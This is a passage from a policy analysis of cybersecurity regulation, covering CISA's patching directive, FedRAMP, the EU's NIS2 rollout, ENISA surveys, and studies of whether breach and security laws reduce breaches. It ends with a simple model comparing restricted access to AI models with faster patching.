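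The check for intruders makes the first day especially busy. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explains that the check is needed because installing a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises, recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether they need to do the check. Within 24 hours they should save evidence from the machine's memory, which is lost when the machine restarts, and then apply the patch. Analysis follows on the second day and a written report on the third. Saving evidence first is sensible because a hurried patch could destroy traces of a break-in, but it means that the most dangerous flaws require specialists in patching and in investigating break-ins at the same time.

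Many agencies are short of such people after the administration's deep cuts to budgets and staff. Butera said that CISA had chosen against a 24-hour deadline and believed agencies could meet a three-day one. He acknowledged that checking for intruders would be new to some agencies and offered CISA's help. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA will soon have the data to settle this disagreement and could publish the share of three-day deadlines that agencies meet.

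CISA has few ways to put pressure on federal agencies to install patches. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the earlier directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines. For the new directive, CISA promises to monitor compliance and support any agency that needs it, but has announced no penalty. Fining an agency would achieve little, because the money would only move within the government and leave less for patching. Agency heads might care more about a public table of results, though naming the slowest agencies would also show attackers which ones to target. CISA could avoid that by delaying publication by a few months.

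### How the rule reaches private companies

The directive binds agencies but doesn't directly apply to the companies that run many of their systems. Agencies have to review their contracts and decide which need changing, and Wiley Rein expects the deadlines to start appearing in new contracts. A contractor that misses a deadline then risks losing business, a stronger sanction than any CISA has over an agency. In October, Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

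Cloud companies face the clearest threat, because they can lose their federal certification. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make its new rules on flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. Six days after the directive came out, FedRAMP (2026) brought the deadline forward to 7 December 2026. Companies that aren't ready by then can keep their certificates until 7 March 2027 if they follow a correction plan, which FedRAMP will announce to every agency. FedRAMP will revoke the certificates of companies that still don't comply after that date.

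The cloud rules are stricter than the directive in requiring companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the companies have evidence otherwise. That seems the safer assumption now that AI can write exploits. The rules are also looser, because they let a company block the route to a flaw instead of patching it, if that puts the flaw out of reach from the internet or prevents automated attacks on it. This makes sense for a service with thousands of customers, where a bad patch would do a lot of damage, but it relies on the block working, and Cloudflare's contest showed that blocks can fail.

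Private customers may also benefit from the government's patching deadlines. A cloud company that runs the same software for a ministry and a bakery will usually patch both at once. The benefit is smaller where a company keeps a separate version of its service for the government.

CISA encourages organisations other than federal agencies to adopt the deadlines voluntarily. Wiley Rein worries that people will misread the deadlines as a schedule for all organisations. A court or an insurer might well ask a company why it took two months to fix a flaw that federal agencies had to fix in three days. Large companies can prepare for that question. A small private hospital with one computer technician can use CISA's published answers to decide what to patch first, but the directive neither requires the hospital to patch nor provides anyone to help with the work.

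## NIS2: what the law requires and what has happened under it

NIS2, a 2022 European Union directive on the security of networks and information systems, requires private hospitals, except small ones, to deal with flaws in the software they run. The directive mainly binds operators, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is its counterpart for makers. Under NIS2, organisations have to manage their own risks, and national authorities check whether they do it well enough. The directive has no equivalent of the American table of deadlines.

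### Who has to comply

NIS2 is a directive, so EU governments have to write its rules into national law. It replaced a 2016 directive that covered fewer sectors and that countries applied unevenly, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. NIS2 covers 18 sectors. Eleven are "sectors of high criticality", including energy, transport, banking, health, water, digital infrastructure and public administration. The other seven include food, chemicals, waste, postal services and some kinds of manufacturing.

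Within these sectors, NIS2 generally applies to organisations that have at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. It also covers a few kinds of organisation of any size, such as internet domain registries. Large organisations in the eleven most critical sectors are usually classed as "essential", and most of the others as "important". Both groups have the same security duties, but authorities supervise the essential ones more closely. A hospital with 300 staff is essential, a clinic with 60 is important, and a village doctor is normally outside the law.

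Writing software doesn't by itself bring a company under NIS2. If the company behind the appointment system ran it for hospitals as a cloud service, NIS2 would probably cover the company, provided it wasn't too small. If the company only sells the software, the directive affects it indirectly, because the hospital has to consider the security of its direct suppliers. The hospital could insist on a contract that gives the company ten days to pass on a patch. A large hospital group might get such a clause, but a single hospital has little bargaining power. NIS2 affects Unpacker's maintainer even less directly, because he supplies the company and not the hospital.

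### Ten measures and no number of days

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the organisation's size and the harm an incident could do. The article lists ten measures as a minimum:

| Measure | What it might mean for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis and security policies | Working out which systems patients depend on most |
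| Incident handling | Deciding who does what when attackers get in |
| Business continuity, including backups and crisis management | Being able to take bookings by phone and restore the database |
| Supply chain security | Asking the appointment system's maker how fast it repairs flaws |
| Secure purchase, development and maintenance of systems, including vulnerability handling and disclosure | Learning of the Unpacker flaw and installing the update |
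| Procedures to assess whether the measures work | Checking that the update reached every machine, or commissioning a penetration test |
| Basic cyber hygiene and training | Teaching staff to recognise hostile emails |
| Cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | Encrypting patient records |
| Staff security, access control and asset management | Keeping a list of machines and closing the accounts of people who leave |
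| Stronger login checks and secure communications, where appropriate | Asking for a code from a phone as well as a password |

Vulnerability handling is only part of the fifth measure, and the directive doesn't set a time limit for installing a patch. In 2024 the European Commission adopted more detailed rules for cloud companies, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and some other digital businesses. These companies must install security patches within a reasonable time, which the rules don't define in days, and record their reasons if they decide not to install one.

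Now that AI is speeding up attacks, a national authority could use this flexibility to decide that the state of the art has moved on and expect faster patching, without waiting for a change in the law. But the flexibility also means that the hospital can't tell whether 35 days is acceptable until an inspector objects.

The sixth measure is the closest NIS2 comes to a testing mandate. It requires procedures for checking that security works, but not a penetration test or any other specific method. An organisation that finds it is falling short must correct the problem without undue delay. As with the EU's rules for banks, whether testing leads to repairs depends on supervisors asking for proof.

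### Reports, managers and fines

An organisation must report a "significant" incident, one that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. The first two deadlines match the CRA's, but a maker reports an attack on a flaw in its product, while the hospital reports an incident that harms or could harm its own services. One attack through Unpacker could therefore require reports under both laws.

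Senior managers must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable for failures. If an essential organisation ignores orders to fix its security, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managerial duties. This is a last resort, but it could make boards take patching more seriously.

Authorities can inspect and audit essential organisations at any time. They act against important ones, such as a clinic with 60 staff, only when they have some sign of a problem, which may not come until after an attack. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4 percent for important ones, whichever is higher. A private hospital with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €10 million.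 Countries can decide whether to fine public administrations.

### Two years of late adoption

Governments had to adopt their national laws by 17 October 2024, and most missed the deadline. The following month the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 countries (*The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2*, 2024). In May 2025 it warned 19 countries that it might take them to court, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Eight Countries Face EU Action Over NIS2 Deadline Failings* later reported that eight still had no law. By March 2026, only France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain still had none, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). Of these, only Spain's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

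In July 2026 the Commission took all of these except Luxembourg to the EU's top court and asked for a lump sum and daily fines. The Record notes that countries rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law before the court rules. The Dutch parliament had approved its law by the end of the month. The law was due to take effect on 15 August and cover about 8,000 organisations, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*.

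Ireland still had no law on 24 August, though the responsible minister expected to finish the legislation by the end of the year (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). France's National Assembly had only just begun to examine its bill on 10 November (Marchive, *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée*, 2026). Two years after the deadline, Ireland, France and Spain apparently still lack a NIS2 law, and France and Spain are among the EU's four largest economies. Hospitals in these countries may have duties under older national rules, but not under NIS2.

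Officials have said that unclear law and the difficulty of complying contributed to the delays, according to The Record. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to address both problems. They would simplify the rules on which country supervises a company that operates in several, and the Commission expected them to ease compliance for about 28,700 companies. The European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree to them. The amendments respond to a real complaint, since each country can write its own version of the rules and add to them. But they also give governments that are already late an excuse to wait for the final text.

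### What organisations told ENISA about money and patches

ENISA runs a yearly survey on how the EU's rules affect security spending. The latest, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), is based on phone interviews with 1,080 professionals, most of them senior, in all 27 member states and all the sectors of high criticality. Of those interviewed, 83 percent worked for large organisations.

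In a survey by Philippou and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents named compliance with laws such as NIS2, the CRA and the EU's rules for banks as a main driver of their security spending. The next most common answer got 42 percent. Respondents could choose up to three drivers, so those who named compliance may not have considered it the most important. The question also combined several laws, so the effect of NIS2 can't be separated from that of the others.

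The median security budget rose slightly from a year earlier, to €1.5 million, and remained at about 9 percent of IT spending. Compliance may therefore have affected how organizations spent their security budgets more than how much they spent. When asked what their spending had achieved, 45 percent of respondents mentioned better compliance, 41 percent better risk management and 35 percent faster detection of incidents. Respondents often decide how the money is spent, so they have an incentive to judge the results favorably.

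Half of the respondents named patching and vulnerability management among the hardest parts of NIS2, followed by business continuity (49 percent) and supply chain risk (37 percent). ENISA takes these answers as a sign that the directive is drawing attention to demanding and essential work. The answers are weak evidence for that, because every option on the list came from NIS2, and respondents would have chosen from the same list whether or not the law had changed their behaviour.

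The figures on patching speed are more useful. ENISA asked how long organisations took on average to patch critical flaws in their most important systems:

| Average time to patch | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Within a week | 8% |
| Within a month | 31% |
| Within three months | 32% |
| More than three months | 28% |
| Variable or not tracked | 1% |

About 60 percent therefore took more than a month. (The survey report's text gives 63 percent, but the figures in its chart add up to 60.) The invented hospital's 35 days would be quite ordinary. Among small and medium-sized organisations, 51 percent took more than three months, although ENISA interviewed only about 180 of them.

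In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56 percent needed a month or longer, so there is no sign of improvement. This doesn't yet show that NIS2 has failed, because ENISA surveys different organisations each year and many countries had no NIS2 law when the latest interviews took place, between May and August 2025. Some of the causes are also hard for any law to remove. The main obstacle to carrying out NIS2's measures, named by 27 percent, was old systems and industrial equipment that operators can't easily update. Another 23 percent named differing rules across countries, and 20 percent named a lack of skilled staff.

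Companies that manage other organisations' IT did worse than average. Forty-five percent took more than three months to install critical patches, and 43 percent had gone a year without any security assessment. This is particularly worrying because an attacker who breaks into one of these companies may get into the networks of all its clients. Across all sectors, 30 percent of organisations had gone a year without a security assessment, as had 63 percent of small and medium-sized ones.

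Still, 83 percent of organisations felt fairly well prepared for ransomware, attacks that lock up data until the victim pays. About 60 percent took over a month to patch critical flaws, so at least four in ten must have felt prepared while leaving such flaws open that long. Some of them may have had excellent backups, but the overlap is a good reason not to treat confidence as a measure of security.

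The survey also gives some idea of how much indirect pressure NIS2 could put on makers. Ninety percent of organisations had some control over supplier risk, and 63 percent required suppliers to meet security standards. Only 48 percent put security requirements into contracts, which the hospital would need to do to hold the appointment system's maker to a deadline.

ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reports that in its 2024 survey, sectors already covered by the first NIS directive did better than newly covered ones on several measures of security management. ENISA credits the directive for the difference. But the sectors already covered include banking and energy, which had more money and other regulators long before the directive existed, and probably would have done better anyway.

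### Sectors that matter more than they are ready

ENISA also rates whole sectors in *NIS360*. The 2026 edition (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026) compares the "maturity" of 22 sectors and subsectors with their "criticality". Criticality combines the harm an incident would do, how quickly people would feel it, and how much the sector depends on computers. A sector is in the "risk zone" if its maturity is below average and lower than its criticality.

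Banking, electricity and telecommunications scored highest on both. The risk zone contains health, railways, shipping, companies that manage other organisations' IT, space, public administration, drinking water and waste water. Gas has begun to move out of the risk zone.

The maturity score has four parts:

- the laws and guidance for the sector, and how well they work;
- how companies manage their risks;
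- how well companies and authorities share information;
- how well prepared companies are to detect attacks and recover from them.

The evidence came from about 300 companies in 25 countries, 100 national authorities, other data and consultations with experts. An algorithm turned this evidence into scores, which ENISA adjusted where the sources disagreed or companies seemed to overrate themselves.

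The adjustment was sensible. Cloud companies and data centres, for example, said they regularly tested their incident response plans, but their supervisory authorities had seen little sign of it. Still, the 300 companies were spread across 22 subsectors, an average of fewer than 14 each, and all of them volunteered. ENISA left the scores for hydrogen and district heating unchanged because so few companies had replied.

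ENISA reports that maturity is rising steadily and attributes this partly to new laws. That link is hard to test because a sector can score higher for having better legislation and more capable authorities. A new law could therefore raise a sector's score even if no company installed patches any sooner. ENISA's risk zone depends on the average, so a sector can fall into it when others improve. This is partly why railways and the two water sectors are now in it.

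The details are more convincing than the scores, especially where companies admit to weaknesses. Nearly two thirds of the water companies surveyed ran no security training for staff or managers. About a third had no arrangements for responding to an incident, or had never tested them. Article 21 requires procedures for checking whether security measures work, but most of the companies checked only some of their measures or none. National authorities confirmed that companies often didn't test their preparedness. Supervisors in the newly covered sectors are also still learning. Many of the authorities that oversee IT management companies lack expertise in the sector, so these companies probably face little risk of a €10 million fine.

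### Incidents that nobody reported

The United Kingdom has required incident reporting since 2018 under its NIS Regulations, which implemented the EU's first NIS directive and remained in force after Britain left the EU. Operators must report incidents with a "significant impact on the continuity" of an essential service, such as water or health care.

The authorities don't publish these reports, and the intelligence agency GCHQ, which collects them, is exempt from freedom of information law. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) instead sent 22 requests to the individual sector authorities. They found 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 (29 percent) concerned cyber incidents. The rest involved other problems, such as a power cut.

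The NCSC, which funded the study, counted 89 "highly significant" and "significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. The count under the regulations was 30, about a third as many, so Ali and Hicks conclude that the regulations may have missed around two thirds of such incidents.

They compared the totals, not the individual incidents, so the estimate is rough. The NCSC also deals with organisations that don't have to report under the regulations, which would make the true share of missed reports smaller. But some of the 30 were surely too minor to be among the NCSC's 89. One was an infected add-on that put links to adult sites on a Scottish health body's website. Another five were separate reports from several Scottish health boards about a single breach at a supplier. If the 89 include few of these 30, the regulations missed more than two thirds.

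The wording of the duty probably explains part of the gap, because a spy who copies data for a year without interrupting a service may never trigger it. NIS2 is wider and also covers incidents that could cause serious harm but haven't yet. A British bill from November 2025 makes a similar change and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also requires reports to go to GCHQ at the same time as to the sector's authority.

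More reports would be of limited use if they left out how the attackers got in. All five cyber incidents that met the reporting threshold for health care in England were ransomware attacks, but the health department held no information on how any of them began, so it couldn't tell whether faster patching would have prevented them.

### One mill's preparations

*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) is a case study of NIS2 compliance, done with Celbi, a Portuguese pulp mill that wanted to prepare before Portugal had adopted its NIS2 law. Coelho works for Celbi's parent company, Altri.

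The team read the whole directive and assumed that Celbi would count as essential, the stricter category. It picked out every provision that might affect the mill, 29 introductory paragraphs and 18 references to articles. It then interviewed Celbi's IT staff to compare these provisions with the mill's existing security, and chose ten areas that needed work. Only secure software development got high priority. The team finally produced 13 guidance documents on subjects such as supplier risk, staff training and incident reporting.

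None of the thirteen is mainly about installing patches, although half of ENISA's respondents found that among the hardest tasks. The team gave preference to areas that Celbi wasn't already working on, so this may not be an oversight. But a company can do a great deal of careful work on NIS2 without shortening its exposure window. Celbi also had help from a university team, an IT department and lawyers. A clinic with 60 staff would have to reuse the published documents, which might not fit its needs.

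Galvão and colleagues cite a study of two Belgian makers of medical supplies, both of which scored better at carrying out security measures than at documenting them. An inspector who asks mainly for documents would create work for companies like these without making anyone safer.

Galvão and colleagues collected no data on Celbi's security before and after the project, so nobody knows whether the guidance helped. The late adoption of NIS2 gives researchers a chance to find out on a larger scale by comparing hospitals in Belgium, which had its law in time, with similar ones in France. They could scan the hospitals' systems from outside, as Bitsight did for the American catalogue, and time how quickly each country's hospitals install the same patch. Counting reported incidents would be misleading, because a country that starts to require reports will record more incidents even if attackers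 succeed less often.

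## Whether security rules reduce breaches

Nobody appears to have tested yet whether the EU's NIS2 directive reduces breaches. Researchers have tested several older rules, mostly American, and many had no measurable effect on the number of breaches. New York's regulation for banks and insurers is the main exception, and the EU's data-protection law may be another.

### Why simple counts mislead

A survey that asks about security and attacks at the same time may find more attacks at better-protected companies, because companies often buy better security after an attack. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian firms, found that those with one or two security employees were about 7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than those with none, though the difference was borderline significant. The employees probably didn't cause the incidents, since some firms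 will have hired them after an attack, and security staff notice attacks that firms without them miss.

Reporting rules also distort breach counts. Fourteen American states began publishing breach reports between 2005 and 2019, which would have raised public counts there even if attacks had not increased. Studies of how share prices react to breaches have a similar problem. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that disclosure rules change which breaches companies announce and how soon, so results from before and after a rule are not comparable.

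The bias can also make security measures look too good. Britain's voluntary Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have certain basic protections. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to claim on their insurance, and that the government could "now prove" the scheme worked. But careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have made fewer claims without one. The UK government also commissioned an evaluation that surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but this comparison can't separate the certificate's effect from existing differences between the two groups.

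### Comparing changes instead of totals

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a similar group without it. Suppose one country passes a law on patching hospital computers and its neighbour doesn't:

| | Breaches in the year before | Breaches in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the law | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Hospitals without the law | 40 | 60 | +20 |

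Breaches rose by 5 in the country with the law and by 20 in a neighboring country without it. If the first country would otherwise have had the same rise as its neighbor, the law prevented 15 breaches, even though the total rose.

This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the law.

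The method doesn't solve the reporting problem. Suppose the law also required hospitals to report breaches, and they disclosed 15 that they would previously have kept quiet. The first country's count would then be 70 and its rise would match its neighbour's, so the law would appear to have had no effect even though it had prevented 15 breaches.

### Whether precautions work

A security rule can prevent breaches only if the precautions it leads to are effective. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tested whether precautions work, using an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 2,020 of the 2,500 selected firms responded. The survey asked which of 20 security controls each firm used and whether it had to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

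The researchers selected six basic controls: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software its maker still supports. The initial results showed the misleading pattern, with firms that had all six about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack than similar firms without them.

To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that leads some firms to take more precautions but has no other connection with whether they suffer attacks. A lottery for free security software would be ideal, because if the winners later had fewer attacks, the software would be the only likely reason. The researchers had no lottery, so they used a government directive from June 2017, which despite its name was more than 140 pages of guidance. They compared firms that said they had fully implemented it with firms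 that knew about it but hadn't.

Of the 993 firms that knew about the directive, 384 had fully implemented it. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, these firms were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 6 points less likely to have handled an attack. If the controls explain that whole 6-point gap, dividing it by the 15-point gap implies that having all six lowers the chance of an attack by about 38 points. For the firms most at risk, which are large and have high revenue, online sales and cloud services, the chance would fall from 80 percent to 42 percent.

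The estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent margin of error runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5.

Three things must also be true for the instrument to be valid. Firms that implemented the directive must have used more controls than firms that didn't, and the data support this. The two groups must otherwise have been equally likely to suffer attacks. And implementing the directive must have affected attacks only through the controls the study counts.

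The last condition is the most doubtful. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the directive as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm probably also sets up its controls more carefully and watches its network more closely. Among firms with all six controls, 47 percent of those that had implemented the directive had handled an attack, compared with 65 percent of those that hadn't. The researchers attribute this to timing, since firms in the second group may have added their controls after an attack. If some of the difference comes from vigilance, the study overstates the effect of the six controls.

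Gandal and colleagues worry instead that some firms implemented the directive because of an attack. This would make the controls look less effective than they are, so the researchers consider their estimate conservative. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger. The survey question also covered failed attacks, so the result doesn't measure breaches alone. The survey left out finance and health because other authorities regulate them.

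Even if the controls work this well, publishing advice doesn't get most firms to adopt them. Fewer than one in five firms that answered the survey had fully implemented the Israeli directive. The Record reported that fewer than 1 percent of eligible British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate.

### Laws that mainly require disclosure

Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data. Lawmakers hoped that companies would invest in security to avoid bad publicity and that customers would leave careless companies. The states acted in different years, which let Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) use difference-in-differences in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* to test whether the laws reduced breaches from 2005 to 2019.

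The study found that the laws reduced neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed. Laws that let victims sue did no better. To avoid relying on breach reports, the study also examined complaints of identity theft and fraud. These showed some decline in identity theft up to 2010, but none over the whole period.

Vaaler and Greenwood overstate their results when they call them "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data are good enough to rule out any effect that matters. By their standard, a change in the number of exposed records matters only if it is a fall of more than 80 percent or a similarly large rise. Their margin of error for the number of breaches includes a fall of more than a fifth.

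The study's comparison between states could also miss a real effect on large companies. A state's law usually protects its residents wherever the company is based, so a company with customers across the country had to follow California's law from 2003 even if its own state had none.

Still, there are good reasons to think the effect was small. Greenwood blames a "general numbness" to news of breaches, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024). If customers don't react, a company has little to fear from telling them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found that an American retailer lost no revenue after a large breach, although one retailer may not be typical.

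Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied the laws' provisions separately and found more hopeful results. Kesari compared each state with a weighted mix of other states with similar trends before the law changed. Basic duties to notify customers, and rights to sue, reduced reports of identity theft by only 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports by about 10 percent, as did covering breaches of encrypted data. Reports rose by about 5 percent where companies had to disclose even breaches they thought were low-risk, perhaps because people who get many warnings stop acting on them.

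Kesari's result is consistent with the finding on breaches, because identity theft can fall while breaches continue if people who are warned cancel their cards in time. Notifying regulators had a larger effect, possibly because a regulator can investigate a company, while most customers can do little more than complain.

### The EU's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, requires companies that hold EU residents' personal data to protect it appropriately as well as report breaches to regulators, and it allows large fines. Because it applies to many companies outside the EU, *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) could study its effect on American ones.

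The study covered 1,013 firms and used health, banking and insurance companies, which already worked under stricter data laws, as a comparison group. After May 2018, firms exposed to the GDPR invested more than the comparison firms and became less likely to report a breach. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, puts the difference at 10 fewer breaches a year and says a fall in hacking and malware appears to explain it.

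The comparison group is a weakness. If attackers turned to hospitals after 2018 for reasons unrelated to the GDPR, firms outside health care would look safer by comparison even if it had done nothing. But New York began regulating the security of many banks and insurers in 2017, and if that reduced their breaches, the study understates the GDPR's effect.

The GDPR was also expensive. Motoki and Pinto found that firms exposed to the law lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value in the week it became enforceable, or up to $76 billion in total. They estimate that the breaches it prevented would have cost firms $205 million to $561 million a year. But the GDPR also restricts how companies collect and use data, so most of the loss in market value may be unrelated to security.

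Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, avoided relying on companies' own reports by counting packages of stolen data that criminals traded online between 2017 and 2023. The number of packages from countries under the GDPR fell by about 60 percent compared with other countries, but the number of records in them did not fall, because in the long run each package was nearly 70 percent larger. Frailey argues that the law made small targets less worth attacking, so larger targets made up more of the remaining breaches.

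The number of breaches looks like a poor measure of success, because a law can cut it by more than half and still leave as many people's data for sale. Companies may also have become less attractive targets by keeping less data rather than by protecting it better. Frailey cites an estimate that EU firms cut their data storage by 26 percent compared with American ones.

*Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), an analysis by France's data-protection regulator, CNIL, estimates that GDPR produced between €585 million and €1.4 billion in benefits by reducing identity theft. The estimate relies on two earlier studies, which found that breach notification reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent and 2.5 percent. CNIL also reports that the share of French companies that had recently updated their security rules rose from 14.2 percent in 2015 to 18.3 percent in 2019, then fell to 12.1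 percent by 2022. Any effect of GDPR on these updates may therefore have been temporary.

### New York's regulation and three that did nothing visible

The best evidence on security mandates comes from a 2021 dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Grindal, in *What Work?*, examined four American measures:

- a Massachusetts law that requires companies with residents' personal data to run a written security programme, including technical measures such as encrypting laptops;
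- the HITECH Act, a 2009 federal law that raised the penalties for exposing health records;
- the Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham Hotels over poor security;
- New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies.

Grindal collected the breach reports that companies must send to state governments. For each measure, he estimated the trend in breaches beforehand and checked whether it changed afterwards, allowing for the measure's gradual introduction and for changes in reporting rules. He found no effect for the first three measures. There were about 27 fewer breaches in the year after New York's regulation.

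Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rule seemed to work. The rule has a narrow scope, covering banks, insurers and similar companies supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services, so the department knows which companies it has to check. There are more than 3,000 of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*.

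The state's final rule set mandatory standards for protecting networks and customer data and required companies to report attacks to the regulator (Insurance Journal, 2017). Companies must assess their risks, run penetration tests, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and certify each year that they comply.

The penalties followed inspections as well as companies' own reports. Hinshaw's *New York DFS Fines Mortgage Lender $1.5M* (2021) reports that examiners found a 2019 breach during a routine visit in 2020. A criminal had tricked an employee and entered the employee's email account four times, and the lender had not told the regulator within the required 72 hours. In another case, two life insurers paid $1.8 million after the regulator alleged that they had certified their compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, according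 to *New York Department of Financial Services announces a $1.8 million settlement* (2021).

The fall in breaches probably came before any of these fines, because the department reached its first settlement only in March 2021. If the regulation caused the fall, companies must have responded to its requirements, the examiners or the threat of a fine.

An effect of 27 breaches is small across more than 3,000 companies, and a chance dip or some other change in 2017 could have caused part of it. Some companies may also have hidden breaches, as the mortgage lender did. Grindal doesn't think the effect would occur in every setting, and wants states to standardise their breach reports so that researchers can measure such effects better.

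### What separates the rules that seem to work

One success out of four isn't enough to establish which feature mattered, but the failures help narrow it down. Massachusetts also specified controls and the HITECH Act also had penalties, but in both cases officials mostly investigated after a breach. New York's examiners visited companies before anyone knew of a problem, so active supervision may well explain its success. Kesari's finding on notifying regulators fits this explanation. So does the fact that US federal agencies, which CISA scans and reminds, met its patching deadlines more often than other organisations did.

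The case for requiring particular controls is weaker. The GDPR lets companies decide what security is appropriate, but seems to have reduced breaches. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, concludes that laws requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend more on how well an organisation uses a control than on whether it has one. For example, multi-factor authentication prevented 99 percent of break-ins to individual accounts in one of the studies, but was the least effective of eleven controls in another that compared whole organisations.

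The review makes a good argument against box-ticking, but the argument is weaker against New York's approach. The two life insurers had ticked the box for multi-factor authentication, and the regulator still pursued them because they hadn't fully put it in place. A list of controls gives an examiner something definite to check, but companies can treat it as paperwork if no one examines them.

A company can fully comply with a law that only requires disclosure without improving its security, and it has little reason to improve if customers don't react. Penalties for poor security give it a reason, if someone is likely to notice the poor security.

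### How far the results carry over to AI-assisted attacks

All these results predate AI models that can find and exploit flaws at an expert level. The review of 18 studies excluded research from before 2017 because ransomware had since changed the threat. A reviewer applying the same standard in late 2026 might have to exclude nearly all the results above.

Basic precautions probably still help, since the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described in November used familiar weaknesses. New York's financial regulator seems to agree. On 21 May 2026 it published two letters, one on the heightened threat and one on advanced AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, the first lists measures to give attackers fewer ways in, detect them sooner and recover faster. The AI letter refers security chiefs to those measures and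 adds advice on vulnerabilities. It also encourages companies to review their backups and plans for restoring critical operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. In the review, the most effective measure was reducing the number of ways into a network, followed by patching quickly. One study found fewer insurance claims among organisations that patched serious flaws within seven days. But seven days may no longer be fast enough now that AI can turn some published fixes into working attacks. Most organisations in ENISA's survey took more than a month. Taking a system off the internet should lose less of its effect, because it also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

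Cheaper attacks could also undo part of the effect Frailey found. In Frailey's model, criminals attack only when they expect to gain more than the attack costs. The GDPR made small companies less profitable to attack, but if AI cuts the cost of an attack far enough, they become worth attacking again. Precautions that work mainly by diverting criminals to easier targets will also protect less when criminals can afford to attack everyone.

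A supervisor can respond by requiring more, though New York has been slow to do so. It amended its regulation in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. The last, on authentication and a complete inventory of systems, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's Cyber Rules Ramp Up Pressure on Security Officers* (2025). The first AI models with expert hacking skills appeared months later. Researchers could compare New York's insurers with similar ones in states with weaker rules to see which group suffered more in the attacks of autumn 2026.

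## Comparing the measures on the same terms

Researchers have studied security rules one at a time, and nobody appears to have compared limiting access to AI models with fixing software flaws faster. A simple calculation can put the two on one scale, but its numbers are invented, so it is useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the answer.

### A head start in flaw-months

Suppose a new AI model can find N flaws in widely used software. Makers and maintainers fix r of them each month, and a restriction keeps attackers from finding any of them for D months. Each unfixed flaw that attackers can find adds one flaw-month of exposure per month.

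When attackers get a comparable model, N − rD flaws remain. Repairs continue at the same pace, so the number falls in a straight line and reaches zero after another (N − rD)/r months. Total exposure is the area of the triangle under that line:

exposure = (N − rD)² / 2r

The formula holds while rD is below N. Beyond that point defenders have fixed everything in time, and exposure is zero. With 1,000 flaws and 50 repairs a month, it gives these results:

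| Measure | Flaws left when attackers arrive | Exposure in flaw-months |
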